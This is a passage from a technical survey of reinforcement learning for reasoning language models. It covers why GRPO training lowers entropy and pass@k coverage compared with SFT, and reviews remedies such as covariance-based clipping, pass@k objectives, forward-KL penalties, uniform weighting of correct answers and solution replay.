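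On seven of those problems, the starting model and the SFT model both succeeded at least once, while all four GRPO models failed every time. If a problem's success rate were still 1 in 256, all four models would fail every attempt only about 2% of the time. The answer to one of the seven is the bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given variance. The starting model gave the correct bound once in 256 attempts, and the SFT model gave it 39 times. The GRPO models never gave it, and more than 80% of their answers used a normal approximation instead.

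The GRPO and SFT models were trained from the same starting model and tested on the same problems, so neither factor can explain why their results diverged. The token limit is also an unlikely cause of the GRPO losses, since tight limits usually hurt starting models more than trained ones. But it may have contributed to SFT's lead if imitating reference solutions taught the model to finish sooner.

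The comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The SFT model learned from outside solutions, while the GRPO models learned only from their own attempts. GRPO also raised pass@1 much more, by 0.23 with groups of eight compared with 0.12 for SFT, so a GRPO run stopped at the same pass@1 as SFT might have lost less, or nothing. Changing the group size or weakening the KL penalty made little difference, so neither setting seems responsible within the range tested. These results come from one small model after 100 updates, whereas DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps.

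*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) removed one of these differences by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct answers to counting and arithmetic problems about sets of integers. It ran both this method and GRPO three times on each of three sets of training problems. GRPO raised the share of correct sampled answers from 42.5% to 70–77%, while fine-tuning raised it to 51–54%. Neither method improved pass@64 on 100 test problems. The starting model scored 98.0% and the GRPO models scored 95.7–96.7%, a difference within the uncertainty of a test this small.

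This is consistent with SFT's wider coverage in Yang's experiment coming from the reference solutions and not from imitation itself. But the starting model already scored 98%, so no method could have gained more than two problems out of 100. A benefit as small as SFT's 0.8-percentage-point gain in Yang's experiment would have been impossible to detect.

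## Why entropy falls during training, and what the fall does

In Yang's controlled runs, GRPO reduced the variety of a model's answers much more than SFT did. Low entropy is an obvious possible cause. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as they trained on mathematics and programming. Without measures to maintain it, entropy dropped steeply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

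### Which updates lower entropy

A language model computes a score z for every token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b). Raising one logit makes its token more likely and all the others less likely. The effect on entropy depends on how likely the token already was:

∂H/∂z_a = −π(a) × (log π(a) + H)

Multiplying by each logit's change Δz_a and adding up over all tokens gives, for small changes,

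ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) × (log π(a) + H) × Δz_a = −Cov( log π(a), Δz_a )

The average of log π(a) is −H, so the bracket is a token's log-probability minus the average, and the sum is a covariance. Entropy therefore falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. If only one logit rises, entropy falls if that token's probability is above exp(−H) and rises if it is below.

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.80 nats, so the dividing line is 0.45.

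| | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| First logit raised by 1 | 0.86, 0.09, 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Third logit raised by 1 | 0.60, 0.17, 0.23 | 0.95 |

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average update changes each token's logit by η × π(a) × A(a), where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the token's probability and A(a) is its advantage. Suppose the model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first leads to a right answer. The first token's advantage is 0.3 (its reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.7), the other two have advantages of −0.7, and entropy falls by about 0.099η. If only the third token leads to a right answer, entropy rises, but only by about 0.032η. Success with a rare token raises entropy more slowly than success with a common token lowers it, partly because the model seldom samples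 the rare token.

Entropy usually falls because models tend to be right when they are confident, so likely tokens tend to have positive advantages. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled that of entropy loss. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model's most likely answers are less reliable. The derivation is only approximate for a real model because it gives every token in every context its own adjustable logit, whereas contexts in a real model share weights. The check also treated each whole answer as a single choice, so it supports the predicted direction better than the predicted size.

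A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but for the top 0.02% of tokens it was 5.65.

### A law linking accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between entropy H and test accuracy R in their runs:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The curve fitted more than 200 measurements per run. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. For the Qwen2.5 family, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

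If the law holds down to zero entropy, accuracy can't exceed its value there, b − a. With made-up constants a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 0.27 at 0.5 nats, 0.38 at 0.1 nats and 0.40 at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats could then gain only two more percentage points, however long it continued.

This is a good forecast for runs in which nobody controls entropy, but it is weak evidence that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues note that other models, and training on off-policy data, have shown different patterns.

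*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests this more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level of 0.37 nats. Entropy dipped early and then fluctuated around that level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 34%, compared with 31% under ordinary GRPO. If accuracy could rise only as entropy fell, this model should have gained very little. The ceiling b − a therefore seems to apply to runs without entropy control, not to reinforcement learning in general.

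The law also predicts that accuracy rises on every benchmark as entropy falls. In the same study, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench to +0.63 on IFEval, and was weak on several mathematics benchmarks.

### Removing updates to find the cause

To test whether positive advantages drive the fall in entropy, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained one copy of the model without negative-advantage tokens and another without positive-advantage tokens. The table shows these and other runs from the study. Accuracy and pass@64 are percentages, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

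| Training | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Upper clipping bound raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower clipping bound moved down to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
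| Lower clipping bound moved up to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Positive advantages weighted by entropy | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

Training without negative advantages left entropy slightly lower than ordinary GRPO did, while training without positive ones raised it to more than twice its starting level. The covariance formula explains both results, because most sampled tokens are already likely, so rewarding them concentrates probability further and punishing them spreads it to the alternatives. The experimenters changed the suspected cause directly, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation.

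*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a narrower cause: the model keeps training on tokens it has already mastered, meaning tokens in correct answers to which it already gives a probability of at least 0.99. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, entropy fell during ordinary training and rose when the researchers left these tokens out.

The result shows that mastered tokens contribute to the fall in entropy, but not that they contribute more than other positive-advantage tokens. Leaving them out also removes part of the positive side of the update while keeping all of the negative side, which should raise entropy whichever positive tokens are dropped. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* dropped a small random share of positive-advantage tokens, and entropy still ended higher than under ordinary GRPO (0.058 against 0.018). Du and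 colleagues did not report a comparison with randomly chosen tokens.

### Clipping, repeated updates and similar problems

The clipping rule also affects entropy. The upper bound mainly prevents increases in the probability of unlikely tokens with positive advantages, and those increases would have raised entropy. The lower bound mainly prevents further decreases in the probability of unlikely tokens with negative advantages, and those decreases would have reduced entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by using random rewards, so that confident answers earn no more than unconfident ones. It proves that, under certain conditions, the upper bound still lowers entropy and the lower bound still raises it.

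The runs in the table above are consistent with this. Raising the upper bound increased entropy, and so did tightening the lower one. Removing clipping left entropy at 0.067 instead of 0.018, so the standard bounds made the fall worse. But they did not start it, because entropy still dropped from 0.37 to 0.12 with a single update per batch, when there is essentially nothing to clip.

Further updates on the same batch amplify the existing trend in entropy. Under the standard bounds, increasing the number of updates from one to four lowered entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. The extra updates raised the reward on training problems but added less than one point of average accuracy on the test problems, while pass@64 fell by three points. With the higher upper bound, where entropy was already rising, extra updates made it rise faster.

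Training on problems that resemble each other also lowers entropy. The same study compared randomly drawn training sets with less varied sets of the same size, made by selecting clusters of similar problems. The less varied sets led to lower entropy at every size but one.

### When fine-tuning has already used up the entropy

A model can also have low entropy before reinforcement learning begins. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* fine-tuned two programming models on 5,000 problems, saved copies after different numbers of passes through the data, and trained each copy with the same 400 steps of GRPO. It repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

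| Model | SFT passes | Entropy before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

Developers often pick the fine-tuned copy with the highest pass@1. For the Qwen model, that copy was the worst one to train further.

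The proposed explanation is a chain of events. Long fine-tuning lowers entropy, so the rollouts in a group become nearly identical and earn identical rewards, which leaves GRPO with no gradient. The reward variance shows how much signal remains. If S of g rollouts are right, the variance within the group is (S/g)(1 − S/g). Averaged over many groups, with a success probability of p, this is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

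Before GRPO, the most fine-tuned Qwen model had a pass@1 of p = 0.187, which gives a variance of 0.133 for groups of eight. One run fell to p = 0.02 after 200 steps, where the variance is 0.017. Below p = 0.083, all eight answers get the same reward in more than half of groups. The DeepSeek copies started at no less than four times that threshold, and all of them improved.

Entropy matters even though it is not in this formula, because pass@1 is an average over problems. A model that solves every problem 20% of the time and a model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 0.2, but only the first can give useful groups. The calculation uses the average success rate for every problem, so it underestimates how many groups are unanimous whenever success rates differ between problems.

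Still, the chain leaves much of the damage unexplained. Without a gradient, a model can stop improving, but it wouldn't obviously get worse. In the run that fell to 0.02, pass@1 dropped from 0.187 to 0.085 in the first 50 steps, before the average crossed the threshold. The study suggests that momentum in the optimizer and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) caused further harm, but did not test this. Pass@10 also recovered from 0.18 to 0.33 after step 200, which would be odd if training had stopped working.

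Attempts to rescue the most fine-tuned Qwen model failed. In the seed tested, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered its peak pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. Adding entropy indiscriminately through label smoothing, which trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability, did not help either. The label-smoothed model had a pass@1 of 0.600 before GRPO, but its pass@10 never exceeded 0.214 in the tests during training. Either GRPO ruined the model within 50 steps or the two tests were not comparable.

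The inversion may also be smaller than it appears from the peak scores. In a separate test with 128 answers per problem, the Qwen model given one pass of SFT had a pass@10 of 0.597 after GRPO, and the one given 5.8 passes had 0.553. That gap is 0.044, compared with 0.325 in the peak scores. All five Qwen copies scored lower after GRPO than before. The results are a good reason to distrust pass@1 when choosing a model to train, but they do not establish that low entropy caused the failures.

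### Ways to keep entropy up

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective, but its strength is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

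*DAPO*'s higher upper clipping bound acts less directly, by letting unlikely tokens gain more probability, which raises entropy under the covariance formula. It only has an effect if each batch is used for several updates, and it does not target a specific entropy level. Du and colleagues saw entropy explode with it in one of their setups.

Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens with the highest covariance. For each sampled token, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average. Clip-Cov randomly picks about two in every 10,000 tokens, all from those with a high product, and ignores their gradients. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest products, which made up 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. With KL-Cov, entropy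 stayed more than ten times higher than the level at which ordinary GRPO flattened out.

| Method | 7B model, seven benchmarks | 32B model, seven benchmarks | 32B model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Higher upper bound | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

The higher bound helped early on, but those runs later became unstable and their accuracy declined.

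*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reported smaller benefits. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised pass@64 by three to five points over ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch, but neither improved average accuracy. The two studies used different 7-billion-parameter models, and Cui and colleagues reported their largest gains on their 32-billion-parameter model.

Raising the lower clipping bound can also protect unlikely tokens, because their probabilities stop falling sooner. In the same study, this raised entropy from 0.018 to 0.047 but reduced both average accuracy and pass@64. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), entropy rose throughout training when the lower bound allowed a 10% drop in a token's probability, and fell rapidly towards zero when it allowed 20% or more. Accuracy suffered at both extremes.

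Other methods steer entropy towards a chosen value. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* gives positive advantages less weight when entropy is below 0.2 nats and more weight when it is above. This method had the highest average accuracy in the study, though only 0.7 points above ordinary GRPO. Du and colleagues leave out mastered tokens only in answers whose entropy is below a target. This kept entropy near the target in all three of their models.

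Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, recorded the effects of adding such controls to small agents that use tools. A search agent with 4 billion parameters collapsed when trained without entropy control. Adding an entropy bonus made its entropy explode, and a smaller bonus did the same more slowly. Raising the upper clipping bound only delayed the collapse. Clip-Cov, combined with a redesigned reward, stopped entropy from rising or falling uncontrollably, but accuracy still peaked and then declined.

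A 14-billion-parameter coding agent rewarded only when its code passed the tests also collapsed. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and by then its outputs were around four tokens long. Adding Clip-Cov and a KL penalty prevented the next run from collapsing. A later version with several more changes stayed stable for 146 steps but learned nothing, which Verma attributes to tasks that were too hard for the model. Many of these versions changed more than one thing, so we can't tell from the logs how much each control contributed.

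Controlling entropy does not always prevent a breakdown either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then almost every rollout was wrong, so most updates had no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Entropy can also rise before a crash.

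### What low entropy does to a model's answers

A model can have low entropy and still be accurate. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also tested GTPO, another variant of GRPO, which drove entropy close to zero early in training. When the resulting models took the most likely token at every step, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61% on MATH500 and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71%.

A clearer effect of falling entropy is overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compared the probabilities a model gave to its own right and wrong answers. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, so a high probability became a weaker sign that an answer was right. Pushing entropy down further made the overconfidence worse, and adding an entropy bonus reduced it.

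It is less clear whether low entropy explains the loss of coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature to restore their trained model's entropy, it still trailed the base model at large k, so a lack of randomness at test time cannot be the whole explanation.

However, the test does not show that low entropy during training is harmless, because a higher temperature can't undo what the model has learned. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities but keeps the tokens in the same order, and two distributions with equal entropy can still favour different tokens. Suppose training changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. A temperature of about 2.8 brings entropy back to 0.80 nats, but the third token now has a probability of 0.056 instead of 0.10. A solution that needs three such tokens would be less than a fifth as likely as before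 training. The higher temperature also adds mistakes elsewhere in the answer.

Token entropy can also miss narrowing that reduces coverage. A model may vary its wording freely while always using the same strategy, and in Liu's model, the shift between strategies is what reduces coverage. Conversely, entropy can fall with little change in coverage. In the fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, entropy nearly halved between one and 5.8 passes of SFT, yet pass@64 before GRPO stayed between 0.90 and 0.93.

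The best evidence for a link between entropy and coverage comes from comparing the 19 trained models in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. The four with entropy below 0.02 had a pass@64 of 67.7% to 71.3%, and two of them scored below the starting model's 68.4%. The ten with entropy above 0.1 all scored between 72.0% and 75.8%. Average accuracy showed no such split. Coverage did not rise steadily with entropy, however. A model at 0.023 reached 73.2%, and the highest-entropy model did no better than several with a quarter of its entropy. The scores are also noisy, because two of the five benchmarks are AIME sets with only 30 problems each, and one AIME problem moves the average by 0.7 points. Very low entropy seems to go with a narrower range of solutions, but raising entropy beyond a moderate level brought no further gain in coverage.

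## Training objectives meant to keep a wider range of solutions

Some researchers have changed the training objective itself instead of controlling entropy. Their methods can also help identify why solutions narrow. If changing only the objective restores a wider range of solutions, the old objective was part of the problem.

### Optimizing pass@k directly

Ordinary training maximizes pass@1, so an obvious alternative is to maximize pass@k. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that this multiplies the ordinary gradient for a problem with success probability p by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), the same marginal value as in the overtraining argument. The factor is k times the chance that k − 1 other samples all fail. With k = 8, it is 0.06 for a problem the model solves half the time and 6.9 for one it solves 2% of the time, so the harder problem's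 weight relative to the easier one is 111 times what it would be under pass@1. GRPO also shifts weight toward harder problems, though much less. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it increases that relative weight by a factor of 3.6.

A trainer doesn't know p and has to work from a group of rollouts. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, define a rollout's advantage by comparing sets of k rollouts from the group:

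A = (average best reward in sets that include the rollout) − (average best reward in sets that leave it out)

Because the formula uses the best reward in each set, it also works with partial credit, in which case the objective is called max@k. With right-or-wrong rewards, it reduces to pass@k. For groups of eight and k = 4, the advantages are:

| Right answers in the group | GRPO, right / wrong answer | Pass@4, right / wrong answer |
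|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.43 / −0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.03 / −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

Once five of the eight answers are correct, every set of four contains at least one correct answer, so the problem no longer contributes to the update.

### Noise, interference and the case against pass@k as a target

Estimates of this gradient can be noisy. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that drawing random sets from the rollouts adds variance, which an exact formula over all possible sets removes. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced PKPO, which works for any k up to the number of rollouts. Takashiro and colleagues point out that one of its estimators never gives a negative advantage. If one answer in eight is right, for example, it gets an advantage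 of 1 and the wrong ones get 0. The gradient is still correct on average, but the lack of negative advantages makes it noisier. Subtracting a suitable baseline, which gives the values in the table, reduced gradient variance by 77.4% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher than with PKPO on that model and 5.2% higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but may be a poor training objective. The objective gives the most weight to problems the model almost never solves, but sampling seldom produces a correct answer to learn from on these problems. A better estimator can't help when none of the sampled answers are correct. As the model concentrates on one answer per problem, its probability of solving each problem approaches 0 or 1 and pass@k becomes almost the same as pass@1, so the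 objective no longer favours exploration when the model needs it most.

The objection is weaker when the model occasionally succeeds. PKPO made progress on hard tasks where pass@1 training had stalled, and gradually changing k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

Training on a pass@k objective can lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to problems sharing the same model weights. Suppose an update raises the success rate on the problem solved 2% of the time by 0.01 and lowers it on the one solved 50% of the time by 0.02. The sum of their pass@8 scores rises by about 0.07, but their average pass@1 falls. In experiments by Lochab and colleagues on three models, training on a pass@k objective left pass@1 between 4.7 and 6.7 points below GRPO's, while pass@64 was higher by 3.1, 0.2 and 2.8 points.

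Optimizing a pass@k objective perfectly would still not make a model use different correct answers more equally. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the policy that best balances pass@k against the usual KL penalty, and under that policy the correct answers to a problem keep their relative probabilities, as they do with an ordinary reward.

### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), follows from their overtraining argument that updates on problems the model can already solve add little at large k. It estimates how much pass@k could still gain from each problem. If m of n rollouts are right, and all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected gain per unit increase in the success rate is

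u(m) = k × Π (n − m + j)/(n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used n = 8 and k = 16. The weight on a group's update is 6.0 with no right answers, 2.1 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. With four or more, the weight is below 0.09 and BBG skips the update. As in the restricted runs described earlier, groups with no right answers still produce an update, and right answers get 0.3 times the normal weight.

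The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, starting model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, starting model | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
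| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 63.3 |

BBG is slightly less accurate than GRPO at k = 1 but more accurate by k = 4. Its ten-point gain over the starting model on AIME amounts to only three problems. On two larger benchmarks, BBG only matched the starting model at k = 256 (78.5% on OlympiadBench, and 81.1% against 80.9% on Minerva).

The best comparison for gating is a run that also gave right answers less weight but trained on every problem. Relative to that run, gating raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 78.5% on OlympiadBench and from 77.9% to 81.1% on Minerva, but lowered pass@1 by 1.4 and 1.8 points respectively. Simply skipping problems with six or more right answers achieved most of the pass@256 gain, reaching 77.2% and 80.8%. The exact weights therefore seem to matter less than skipping easy problems, though each method had only one run.

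### Changing the direction of the KL penalty

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) swaps the order of the two models in the usual KL penalty, because that penalty does little to protect rare solutions. The swapped version, KL(starting‖trained), is often called forward KL. Researchers describe it as mass-covering because it becomes large when the trained model gives very little probability to answers that the starting model often wrote.

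Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from the starting model. Problems with at least six right answers (seven for Qwen models) went into a set to preserve, and the rest into a set to explore. On the explore set, the model trained for reward without any penalty. On the preserve set, it received no reward and trained only to keep giving probability to stored right answers, which amounts to SFT on the starting model's own work. A second version used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure.

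The first three columns below show results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to write SQL queries. Bird is the benchmark it trained for, and Spider is another set of databases. "Greedy" means taking the most likely token at each step. The last two columns show averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for models trained on mathematics, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

| | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Llama, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics |
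|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 55.1 | 65.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Usual KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 54.2 | 70.7 |

On Bird, the direction of the penalty made almost no difference to pass@16. The direction mattered more in the other results, but the trained Llama models still scored below their starting model at large k. When Li and colleagues used every problem for both reward and preservation, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model's, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

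The improvement can't all be attributed to the direction of the KL term, because the new methods also stopped rewarding answers to the easiest problems. BBG does something similar without a KL term.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) object on theoretical grounds in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, the ideal policy tends to be concentrated whichever direction the penalty takes. Both directions preserve the starting model's proportions among these answers, including any strong preference for one of them. They got broader coverage with either direction by rescaling the rewards.

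Forward KL and the usual reverse KL penalty have different effects when strategies succeed at different rates. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under forward KL, if one strategy's reward is higher than every other's by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β/Δ of their starting share, where β is the penalty's coefficient. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often, one succeeds ten percentage points more often than the other, and β is 0.01. The weaker strategy can fall from 50% to just under 5% under forward KL, and to about 0.005% under the usual penalty. The stronger strategy dominates in both cases, but 256 samples would almost certainly include the weaker one under forward KL and almost certainly miss it under the usual penalty.

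Other experiments disagree about which direction of KL is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better mathematics results with the usual reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL much better, but its reference was a modified version of the current model, and staying close to that is a different task from preserving what the starting model knew.

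### Rewarding correct answers evenly

Lochab and colleagues target the mix of correct answers directly. Their method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), adds a penalty when some correct answers are more probable than others. In practice, it divides GRPO's total positive advantage unevenly among the n right rollouts, so that rollout i gets the share

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/π_i) / Σ (1/π_j)

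where π_i is the probability the model gives that rollout and τ sets the strength. Suppose two rollouts are right, one is nine times as probable as the other, and τ = 0.5. GRPO gives each half the advantage, while UCPO gives the common one 30% and the rare one 70%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more drastic correction, dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability. If two outcomes have the same original reward but one is ten times as likely, its adjusted reward is a tenth as large, which cancels the advantage of being sampled more often.

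Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

On every model, UCPO had the highest average pass@64 of the seven methods tested. On the DeepSeek 7B model, a method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantage came within 0.2 points, so evening out correct answers may not be the only way to get this gain.

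Since pass@k can't show whether a model uses more methods, Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that appear in none of the other correct answers to that problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO and 0.215 for UCPO. This measure ignores differences in ordinary wording, but two answers can contain different equations and still follow the same method. UCPO's weights have a similar weakness, since an unusual wording of a common method also has a low probability.

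### Counting solutions instead of texts

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this ambiguity by using tasks in which a program can identify each solution. Their benchmark, ModeBench, covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python, algebra and planning with a limited set of ingredients. In graph colouring, two answers count as the same solution, or mode, if they give the same colouring, however the model words them.

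Simply counting the different correct solutions in a sample would mix up variety with accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead take two correct answers at random and ask how likely they are to be different solutions:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, and PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. Here are two made-up models on a problem with four solutions. Model A is right 20% of the time and uses all four equally. Model B is always right but uses one solution 85% of the time and each of the others 5%.

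| | pass@8 | Different solutions in 8 samples | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.83 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.27 |

Model B leads on the first two measures only because more of its samples are correct.

D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of the five tasks and found lower PCMD after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

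One remedy, replay, stores one example the first time the model finds a new solution to a training problem. Later updates train on all the stored solutions equally, so a solution found once counts as much as one found a hundred times. Replay raised both average pass@8 and average PCMD with two training algorithms and three starting models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B).

Replay adds training on correct answers, which could account for some of the improvement. To test this, a control run replayed stored solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them. Replaying them equally often preserved more variety than the control, with about 0.6 more solutions per graph-colouring problem and similar average accuracy across the tasks. This supports the explanation that solutions disappear because training reinforces them in proportion to how often the model samples them.

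A KL penalty towards the starting model could also preserve variety. Averaged over three tasks, this lowered accuracy more than replay did, but the penalty did better than replay in Python and ingredient planning, where the starting model already used many solutions. Replay can only preserve solutions the model has found at least once.

### Better than GRPO, or better than the starting model?

A method can beat GRPO at large k even when GRPO has not lowered the starting model's coverage. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), plain GRPO raised the pass@32 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 62.7% to 69.4%, and the new method raised it to 73.9%. The test used one seed and could not show whether GRPO loses coverage at several hundred samples. UCPO's gains of 3.5 to 4.8 points at k = 64 are also measured against GRPO, so they show that the objective affects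 coverage but not how much of the starting model's coverage UCPO preserves.

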